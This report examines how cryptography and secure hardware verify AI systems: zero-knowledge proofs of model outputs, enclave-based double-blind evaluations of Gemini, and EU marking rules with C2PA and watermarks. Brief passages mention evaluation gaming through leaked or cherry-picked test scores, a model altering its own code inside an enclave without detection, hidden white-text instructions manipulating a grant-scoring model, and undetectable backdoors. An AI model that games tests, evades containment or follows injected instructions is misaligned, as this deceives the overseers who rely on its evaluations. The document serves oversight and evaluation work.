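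Whatever arithmetic the proof uses, someone still has to vouch for the commitment. A dishonest service could commit to a cheap model, label it with the name of an expensive one, and correctly prove that every reply came from the model it committed to. Ticong notes that customers have to get the commitment from a party they trust, such as the company that developed the model or an evaluator who tested it. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities in much the same way, and in 2011 attackers broke into one of them, DigiNotar, and issued fraudulent certificates.

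A proof also shows that somebody did a computation, but not which chips did it. This matters for one of Anthropic's suggested uses, in which regulators confirm that certain hardware is answering customers rather than training a new model. They would need other evidence to connect the proofs to that hardware. This limitation matters less for an evaluator who wants to know whether the public is getting the model she tested, since she only needs to compare commitments.

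Neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. Its public code repository describes it as an unmaintained research project. The evidence companies can show auditors today is mostly logs, and Amazon's AI service Bedrock doesn't record requests unless the customer turns logging on, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestation by the chip takes much less computation than a FlashProve proof, and it gives stronger evidence than logs if the auditor trusts the chip's maker.

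## Testing a secret model on secure hardware

An outside evaluator needs to hide her test from the company, because it is much less useful once the company has seen it, whereas a customer who wants to know which model replied usually doesn't mind if the provider reads her question. The company, in turn, won't give the evaluator its model. In 2024 OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic tried running a test inside a protected chip that would keep each side's secrets from the other, using public stand-ins for the secrets. The first test with real secrets on both sides was run on a Google model in 2026.

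### Why the tester needs secrecy too

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a leaked test to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model can answer 60% of them. If 300 questions leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it gets those 300 right plus 60% of the other 700, which raises its score to 72% without making it any better at the subject. On a safety test, a developer could train the model to refuse 300 known requests for help with a weapon, but the model might still help someone who worded the request differently.

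Leaks can be accidental. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. When an evaluator tests a model through the company's ordinary online service, the company's computers receive every question in readable form. The company can promise in a contract not to keep copies, but the evaluator can't check that none ended up in a training set.

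She could avoid this by running the model on her own machines. She can download an open model, but the company would have to give her the weights of a secret one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and notes that governments and companies increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national security issue. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

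Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Trask and colleagues mention a company that privately tried 27 versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about two points too high on average. An evaluator therefore also has to limit the number of attempts or publish every score.

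### From the factory to the encrypted weights

Confidential computing can keep both secrets at once. The protected part of the machine, called an enclave, encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key that the chip creates at each start and that no software can read. Someone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Before sending secrets to an enclave, though, each side needs evidence that it is genuine and running the right program. In outline, they get this evidence as follows:

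1. At the factory, the chipmaker fixes secret numbers in the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware before running it.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, as in measured boot. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys for this session.
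4. The company and the evaluator each send a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the session's public key.
5. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms its random number and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can also reject firmware older than a version it chooses.
6. Only then do the two sides release their secrets, in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.

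For the last step, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes storing the weights encrypted and keeping the decryption key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine whose report passes the check. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has its own factory key and signed firmware, and an enclave on the computer's main processor checks the chip's report, according to Ansari. Users therefore depend on both Nvidia and the maker of the main processor.

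The session key in step 3 prevents a dishonest cloud company from passing off another computer as the genuine machine. Without it, the company could forward the evaluator's random number to a genuine machine, pass the signed report back to her, and then receive her questions on a different computer. Because she encrypts her questions with the public key from the report, only the genuine machine, which has the matching secret key, can read them.

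A correct hash shows which program is running, but not what that program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds from public source code for every layer above the chip's firmware. The lowest layers are closed, so users have to trust the chipmaker for those.

Enclaves were designed for a single customer who doesn't trust the machine's owner. Two customers who don't trust each other must also agree on the program beforehand. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. An enclave can run a short program that takes both numbers, reports who has more and deletes everything. Both millionaires read the program first and check its hash.

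An AI company may not want to show the code that runs its model, because that code can also be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two grids of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but she knows it can't send her questions to the company.

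### A product for cloud customers

Intel released its first enclaves for ordinary processors in 2015, and cloud companies began building services on such chips soon afterwards. Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors, which gained similar features later. The H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the report on the pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Nvidia's engineers described the feature publicly in 2023, and the pilot's participants still called it a public beta in 2024.

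The original customers for secure hardware were cloud companies and the businesses that rent their machines. Ansari cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found Nvidia had designed the H100's security features for clouds where many customers share the hardware. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) presents Google's version as a way to protect sensitive data while AI software is using it. Like the blockchain companies that paid for faster zero-knowledge proofs, these customers paid for technology that people in AI governance later adopted.

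Microsoft already sells a service meant to show which model replied. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the hidden instructions. Outsiders can check the enclave's report against that policy.

### The pilot of 2024

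In the 2024 demonstration, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and AISI supplied five entries from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of its confidential data. Harack writes that the demonstration ran code on private data from several organisations, which is more than the participants claimed. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

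Each organisation first made a fake version of its asset in the same format as the real one. A researcher used the fakes to write a short evaluation program in Python that would put the questions to the model. She submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. The model and the questions were sent to the enclave, over encrypted connections, only after staff at both organisations had read, approved and signed the program. The program ran, the result went to the researcher who had started the job, and the enclave erased what was left and shut down.

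The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machines took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%, to transfer the files, run the test and deliver the result. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The participants published these timings but no test score. The test had only five questions, so a score would have meant little.

They left several problems for later. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A large model would need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. The participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted a simple sign of security, like the padlock in a web browser. The padlock may be a poor example to copy, since few people understood it.

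### The first test with real secrets

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed its central goal, because neither side had anything to hide. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that involved secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

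AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. Google was not supposed to see the prompts or the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the tests are evidence that the procedure can work with a commercial model, but they don't show how safe Gemini is.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 test by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret weights |
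| Questions | Five public entries | Unreleased AILuminate prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
| Code open to inspection | All of the evaluation program and the model | Only part of the code that ran the model |
| Who checked the enclave's report | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

Unlike the change of processor, the last three differences matter. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to an agreed list, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report.

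In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the party from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Enclaves are usually defended on the grounds that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to conspire to defeat them, but Google might have been able to do so without Intel's or Nvidia's help, by approving a false report or hiding a leak in the code that AVERI couldn't read. There is no sign that it did, and the arrangement was still much safer than sending the prompts through the ordinary service. An independent cloud company, as in 2024, would have given AVERI stronger assurance.

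Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain a very capable model during a test, because if the model altered its own software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic, since the chip measures software as it loads. Trask and colleagues themselves warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed its report. A model that changed its code this way might also go unnoticed.

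They found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, as the timings from 2024 had suggested. The same few people also keep appearing in this work. Andrew Trask, who proposed encrypting neural networks in 2017, is now affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, is at AVERI. OpenMined says it received several years of support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and early funding from Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and others. Charities and AI companies therefore paid for much of the work. But government interest is growing, and NIST has arranged to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's assets.

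The lack of a suitable AI chip can explain why this kind of test didn't happen before the H100. For the delay from then until 2026, a shortage of people and of paying outsiders fits the evidence better. Computing costs can't explain why it took so long.

### Trusting a chip or trusting mathematics

Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's engineers as saying that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, and the 2024 report gives the same figure. Neither pilot measured it independently. If the figure is right, a test that normally takes 100 hours on one chip would take less than 105 hours in an enclave. At FlashProve's measured ratio of 70 to 95, proving the same work would take 7,000 to 9,500 hours. The enclave can also run the ordinary version of the model, without converting it to whole numbers.

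In return, users have to trust more people and more equipment. The chipmaker must have kept its keys secret and certified only genuine chips, the firmware and other software in the enclave must be free of serious flaws, and the machine must not have been tampered with. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions that outsiders can try to refute and on a correct program for checking it, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the maker of the prover's chips or anyone who has been in the building.

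A thief who extracts the signing key from a genuine chip can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The signature would be valid, like those on Stuxnet's drivers, and a company that believed the report would send the thief its model weights. Cancelling the key afterwards wouldn't get the weights back.

A zero-knowledge proof alone can't keep both the model and the test questions secret, even if proofs come to need much less computation. The company could prove its model's score without revealing the weights, but it has to run the model to make the proof, so it would see the evaluator's questions. Hiding the questions as well would take something like homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which add a great deal of computation. For a large model, an enclave is probably the only practical way to protect both sides at present.

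Memory also limits the size of the model an enclave can hold. The H100 in the Gemini test had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as their next step.

Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing. Anthropic has sketched a workaround in which a small program in a protected environment on an ordinary processor decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. The rest of the system never gets the decryption key. This leaves gaps in protection around the AI chip, and Anthropic would rely on the data centre's owner for physical security. It is also exploring whether outsiders could approve the code and run their own key servers. An evaluator with a key server could refuse to release the key to software she hadn't checked.

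### What it would take to resist a state

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to such hardware can defeat its protections. RAND's report, as quoted by Ansari, warns that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Harack wouldn't rely on such hardware to protect state secrets.

Ansari separates three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing techniques can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups could buy equipment to attack the chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but he argues they couldn't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a state inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

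He therefore thinks governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, but it should make cheating cost the first two kinds of attacker more than compliance, and ensure that an attack by a state leaves traces for inspectors to find. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

This standard suits a treaty that limits computation, because a state that breaks one chip gains very little, but it is much less suited to protecting secret weights. Every machine running the model needs the same weights, so a spy has to break into only one. The company would learn of the theft from the evidence left behind, but by then the thief would have a copy. An evaluator's questions, once stolen, are equally hard to make secret again.

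Protecting these secrets from a state would require either hardware that erases them before an intruder can reach them or a building that both sides guard, like the neutral data centre in Harack's design for treaties. Ansari describes a proposal to put a security processor in a sealed enclosure that wipes its keys when it detects tampering. Its designers expect that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach, and that early versions may have to settle for less.

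*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated twenty ways of governing deployed models. Some commercial technology existed to support fifteen of them, but the paper judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme involving AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and lists how to protect weights strongly without losing performance as an unsolved problem.

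## Laws that require AI content to be marked

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark the text, pictures, sound and video that their AI systems produce, and its explanatory notes mention cryptography as one way to do it. Attaching a signed label to a picture takes a fraction of a second, whereas current hardware still can't protect a secret model from a government.

### The duty in Article 50

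Article 50 of the Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell people about deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, recordings or videos that AI has made or altered and that someone could mistake for authentic. People must be able to see or hear this notice without a special tool, so a hidden mark isn't enough. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance and takes editorial responsibility for it.

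Someone who posts a deepfake they made for fun doesn't have to label it, but the company whose tool they used must still mark the file. The marking duty doesn't cover source code, standard editing or output that only machines read. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*, the package made one change to Article 50, which gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. That deadline has now passed, so the extension no longer applies.

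The Act mentions cryptography in recital 133, one of the notes that explain the law's purpose without creating duties. The recital lists watermarks, metadata (information stored in a file alongside its content), logs, fingerprints and "cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity of content". Provenance is the record of where something came from and what has happened to it since. Companies may choose among these methods, but the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) objects that the Act defines none of these words in terms an engineer could test. For instance, an engineer can't tell from them whether a mark has to survive a screenshot.

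A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is more specific. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil-society groups. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while others must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the section on providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

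IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, describes what the code requires of providers:

- They record in the file's metadata whether AI made or altered the content, and add a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp.
- They also hide a watermark in the content itself.
- They keep existing marks when somebody feeds marked content into their systems, and forbid users to strip marks on purpose.
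- They give the public a free way to detect their marks.
- By 2 February 2027, they make it possible to find the right detector without trying every company's in turn.

Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code combines several methods because no single method currently satisfies the Act. The code doesn't name a technology for the signed metadata. IPTC argues that only C2PA meets the code's description, but *AI Watermarking* (2026) mentions SEAL, a less prominent alternative that also protects metadata cryptographically.

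### A signed history for a picture

C2PA is a standard named after the industry group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It drew on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Those organisations were interested in real photographs as well as fake ones. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its pictures using C2PA.

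The standard calls its signed record a manifest. Suppose an AI tool makes a picture and somebody then crops it.

1. The tool writes down how it made the picture, including the fact that it used AI.
2. It hashes the picture, leaving out the part of the file where the manifest will go. It puts this hash and the hashes of its statements into one summary.
3. It signs the summary with the company's secret key and attaches the company's certificate.
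4. The editing program that crops the picture adds a second manifest. This contains a hash of the cropped picture, a note about the crop and a reference to the first manifest. The program signs it with its own maker's key.
5. A viewer's software hashes the picture it has received and compares the result with the newest manifest. It then checks the signatures, and checks the certificates against a list of trusted signers.

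If somebody changes a pixel without adding an entry, the hashes in step 5 won't match. This procedure is almost the same as code signing and takes just as little computation. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a five-megabyte picture takes five milliseconds.

The viewer has to trust every signer in the chain. The first manifest contains the hash of the uncropped picture, which the viewer doesn't have, so only the editing program could check that hash. A dishonest editing program could attach one picture's history to a different picture.

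### A hidden watermark

A watermark is part of the content. An AI tool can make tiny changes to the brightness of many pixels, following a secret pattern that people can't see but a detector can look for. For text, the tool can make certain words slightly more likely, and the detector counts how often they appear. Google's SynthID watermarks cover text, images and audio, according to *AI Watermarking*.

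This kind of detector gives a probability instead of a proof. Suppose it reads 20 hidden bits from a picture and compares them with the secret pattern. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance half the time. Suppose also that taking a screenshot of a marked picture flips each bit with a probability of 5%. The error rates depend on how many matches the detector requires to classify a picture as marked.

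| Matches required | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | Marked pictures detected after a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 1 in 169 | 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 1 in 4,970 | 92.5% |
| 20 of 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 35.8% |

A longer pattern would reduce both kinds of error, but the designer still has to trade one against the other. A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures a day at the middle setting would wrongly flag about 200,000 of them.

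Taking a screenshot of a picture removes its manifest, because the phone or computer makes a new file from only the colours on the screen. Software that opens the new file finds no failed signature or other warning that the manifest is missing. Copying and pasting text also loses its metadata. Platforms can lose a picture's manifest when they compress uploads. Compression also changes the picture's hash, so a platform that kept the manifest would still need to add its own signed entry.

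Watermarks survive copying better than signatures, but outsiders can't check them as easily. Anyone who knows the secret pattern can remove it from a fake, or add it to a real photograph so that people think it's fake. The treaty sensors of the 1970s had the same problem when both countries held one shared key. A company can avoid this by keeping the pattern secret and running the detector itself, but then the public has to trust the company's answer, which they don't have to do with a signature.

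### What platforms keep and show

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how social media platforms handle marks on AI content. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so the researchers got 17 files. Free checking tools could detect marks in 15 of them. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked after 24 hours whether the platforms had automatically labelled them as AI.

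The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Only the files from Google's Gemini got a label everywhere. TikTok says it checks for C2PA data, but it labelled neither of the files from OpenAI, whose tools attach that data.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. But the marks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors check for had mostly survived, which would be expected if those detectors read watermarks, as Google's does. TikTok consistently attached new signed data recording that it had labelled the file, which would help anyone who received the file later.

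These were easy cases, because nobody had tried to remove the marks. For a harder test, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts, mostly by searching for keywords on subjects such as floods, wars and politicians, and examined 500 of them by eye. Among 400 posts on these risky subjects, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an AI label from the platform. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

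The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its upload test used one account on one day. It also came before the December deadline for older AI systems, so more files may carry marks now. But better marking by AI companies won't help much if platforms remove the marks. Article 50 doesn't address this directly, because its marking duty falls on the companies that provide AI systems. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, mentions prominent labels as one way for large platforms to reduce serious risks, but doesn't require them.

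China and California have gone further on this point. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on much AI content and hidden ones in the metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users what they find. The accompanying national standard also covers watermarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio and to offer a free detector. Under amendments passed in 2025, from January 2027 large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it.

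### Why the law could use cryptography here

The EU adopted its duty to mark AI content in 2024, two years after the first version of the C2PA standard. The gap between code signing and rules on software security was much longer. Lawmakers could act early on AI content because marking it closely resembles message authentication, which cryptographers had worked out by the 1980s. A signer signs the file, and a check of the signature returns yes or no without requiring anyone to understand the model that made the file.

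This fits the explanation that cryptography reaches AI governance slowly where nobody has a formula for the property people want. But it doesn't test that explanation alone, because most of the other obstacles were also missing. Signatures need very little computation, and news organisations, camera makers and software companies had already funded the standard. Developers of marking techniques, who knew the technology, helped draft the code. The Act itself doesn't require signatures, which come from the voluntary code.

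Even here, the yes-or-no answer covers only part of what the law requires, because deciding whether a post is a deepfake takes judgement. Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote detailed rules from the Commission's guidelines, but pairs of researchers who applied them disagreed on up to 21% of posts, depending on the question, before discussing them.

### What a mark can't tell the viewer

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from its truthfulness, and C2PA deals only with the history. Someone can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. The signature will correctly show that the camera took the photograph. Someone can also publish a real photograph of a flood with the wrong city and year in the caption. A picture marked as AI-made isn't necessarily deceptive, since it may be an honest illustration.

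Signers can make mistakes. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' C2PA certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. As with web certificates, the viewer depends on organisations that somebody else has chosen to trust.

A missing mark is even weaker evidence. The file may be a screenshot, the output of an open model run on someone's own computer with marking switched off, or an ordinary photograph from a camera that doesn't sign its images. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* points out that no technology can reliably tell whether an unmarked picture is real.

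The absence of a label told viewers little about whether any of the 400 risky posts was authentic. About 11% of the posts were deepfakes, 14 of which were labelled. If those 14 had been the only labelled posts, 29 of the other 386, or 7.5%, would still have been deepfakes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a missing label as a sign of authenticity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled.

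*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) considers the obvious remedy of treating unmarked content as suspicious. This would work only if people signed nearly everything, including real photographs, and platforms preserved the signatures. Google could make Chrome ask users before opening unencrypted sites because almost every site already had encryption, but most cameras still can't sign a picture. It is also too late to sign the billions of existing photographs at the moment they were taken.

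## A proved test score and what it leaves open

A signature on a picture can show that an AI tool made it, but regulators also want to know how a model behaves, and a test score is some evidence of that. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a company can prove its model's score while keeping the weights secret.

They had in mind a researcher who publishes an impressive but false result for a model that nobody else can run, and a company that advertises a model that passed a test for racial bias and then serves customers a different one. Outsiders are least likely to catch either when the public can't use the model, as with some models that screen job applications or help the police.

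### What the company proves

Suppose a test has N questions and a published answer key. The company claims to know a set of weights with a certain published hash, and that a model with those weights answers a certain number of the questions correctly. It proves this as follows:

1. It turns the model into a long list of simple calculations and publishes the hash of the weights, along with a key for checking proofs.
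2. It runs the model on each question in the usual way and saves the answers.
3. For each question, it makes a zkSNARK showing that the weights with that hash produce that answer.
4. It publishes all the proofs with their answers, so that anyone can mark the test. Alternatively, it makes one more proof that the marking is right, and publishes only the score.

The choice in step 4 affects what outsiders can learn. Suppose a face-recognition model is right 90% of the time overall. If three quarters of the test pictures show white people, the model could be right 99% of the time for them and only 63% for everyone else. Anyone who has the model's answer for every picture can work this out, even if the company never meant to reveal it. A rival can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. Outsiders can't do either if the company publishes only the score.

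The company can also keep the questions secret and publish only their hash. South and colleagues point out that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. It becomes useful when two models take the same committed test, or when a regulator owns the questions.

The proof shows only that a model with that score exists. A dishonest company could keep the audited model for making proofs and run another one for its customers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment integrity gap. To check which model is in use, a customer has to challenge the provider to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash as the audited model's.

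### What a proved score costs

In 2024 the method worked only for very small models. South and colleagues measured the time to prove a single output.

| Model | Weights | Seconds to prove | Seconds to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 15 KB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 | 0.10 | 41 KB |
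| Half of an image generator | 1.07 million | 142 | 0.42 | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT, a small copy of GPT-2's design | 250,000 | 2,781 | 2.69 | 0.7 MB |

Proving time depends more on how much arithmetic a model does than on how many weights it has. nanoGPT has about a quarter of the image generator's weights but does four times as many operations, and its proof took 20 times as long. The prover also needed a 219 GB file.

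Each token a language model writes requires a proof. Proving the answers to a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions and one-token answers would have taken nanoGPT's prover about 32 days on one machine, though several machines could have shared the work. On a programming test, a single 100-token program would take more than three days to prove, and to keep the program secret, the company would also have to prove that the program ran and gave the right results.

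The newer systems handle far larger models. With Solberg's Sable, it costs about 6.4 cents at public prices to produce a 4,096-token proof for a model with 130,000 times as many weights as nanoGPT. At the reported speeds, Sable could prove 1,000 answers on one graphics processor in about 26 hours for $64, and FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours and less than $8. These are estimates, not measurements of a complete test.

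The length and number of a test's prompts can still limit what can be proved. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, would mostly fit FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, since the prompts Solberg used average about 700. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is often given with eight worked examples, which bring the average prompt to about 1,330 tokens. Sable can take the longer prompts, but proving MMLU's 14,042 questions one at a time would use up about three quarters of the proofs it can make before secret weights leak.

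The score also applies to the whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original in unintended ways. When Solberg gave GSM8K to the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B, 92 of its 1,319 answers opened in a step-by-step style, compared with 527 for the whole-number version. The whole-number version got 89.2% of its step-by-step answers right and 94.2% of its direct ones, so the change of style lowered its score.

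ZKMLOps, a framework by Scaramuzza and colleagues, organises proofs into a routine that an auditor can repeat. In their example, a bank proves that its approved credit-risk model calculated a score from approved data, which the regulator fixes beforehand. Each proof shows that the input came from that set, so the bank can't substitute easier cases.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs of single outputs, not whole tests. Proving one output of a credit-type model with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model, but an auditor can wait a second. Five image classifiers with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights each took about 7.8 seconds, although the largest does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. They explain that their proving tool padded every calculation to the same size. These near-identical times are a poor guide to proving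 time for larger models, because they ran each classifier only once and South and colleagues found that proving time grows roughly in line with the number of operations.

The bank's audit returns either "compliant" or "non compliant". "Compliant" means only that the approved model produced the output, whether or not its rates are fair. Scaramuzza and colleagues expect the auditor to combine the result with other checks before issuing a certificate, but someone who sees only the word "compliant" could easily take it to mean more.

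*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* is more careful with a similar design, in which a chip attests to how a language model scored a grant application. It stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". For example, an applicant might hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. If the software that cleans up the document missed them, the chip would sign an accurate record of a manipulated score.

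### The gap between a score and safety

A proof of a test score shows that a relation holds among a few fixed things. For a published hash h, a test D and a score s, it shows that

there are weights W such that hash(W) = h and score(W, D) = s.

The test is a finite list of questions marked by an agreed rule, so anyone with the weights could work through it and get a definite yes or no.

"This system will not cause harm" would have to look more like this:

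for every input x that anyone will ever send, harm(x, f(x, W)) = no,

where f(x, W) is the model's reply. Nobody has the list of inputs, because most of them lie in the future. There is also no agreed formula for harm. It often depends on facts outside the conversation, since the same paragraph about a poison could go to a nurse or to a murderer.

Testing every possible input is practical only for the shortest prompts. Solberg ran his whole-number Qwen3 models on every one-token prompt, one for each of the 151,936 tokens in their vocabulary, to see whether any would push the arithmetic outside its permitted range. There are about 23 billion possible two-token prompts, and the number of possible 1,024-token prompts has more than 5,300 digits.

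Two models can therefore earn the same proved score and behave very differently, for instance if one of them has memorised the test.

### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Testers can use statistics to reason from test requests to future ones. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers draw 1,000 requests independently from those that real users send. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3% and smaller when p is larger. If they see no failures, statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

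At that rate, a service would fail up to 3,000 times in a million requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 clean tests aren't enough to show that. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so it takes about three million clean tests to show that a model fails less than once in a million requests. Proving all of those answers with FlashProve would take about 7,700 hours on one H100, or around $23,000, which a large developer can afford. Writing and marking three million independent questions that resemble real use would be much harder.

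A cryptographic proof removes the doubt about whether the company ran the tests and reported them honestly, but it doesn't improve this bound. Solberg calculates that a single attempt at a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing his check. An auditor could be that confident about the score and still know only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

The calculation also fails if the tests don't resemble real requests. Suppose 1% of requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model gives dangerous answers to a fifth of them. That is 2,000 failures in a million requests, and no number of tests in the other languages would reveal them.

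Attackers are a further problem because they don't draw requests at random. If one rewording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a person who tries 10,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of success. Solberg ran 3,464 passages and prompts from standard tests, plus 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, and none pushed the arithmetic out of range. But he warns that someone who knows the weights could search for an input that does. No efficient testing will find a backdoor that its maker has hidden with a secure signature scheme.

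### Wrong answer keys and models that notice the test

The marking can be wrong too. In "Are We Done with MMLU?" (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked a large sample of MMLU's questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. Some had the wrong answer in the key, some had several right answers, and others made no sense. In the virology section, 57% of the checked questions had errors. If every flawed question had a wrong key, a model that knew everything would score 93.5%. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that score, because the proof uses the same key.

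South and colleagues accept that a proved result "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". They would like researchers to build better tests, including tests for groups that the usual categories miss, such as women from a particular ethnic group. Their method can prove the results of such a test but can't determine which questions the test should include.

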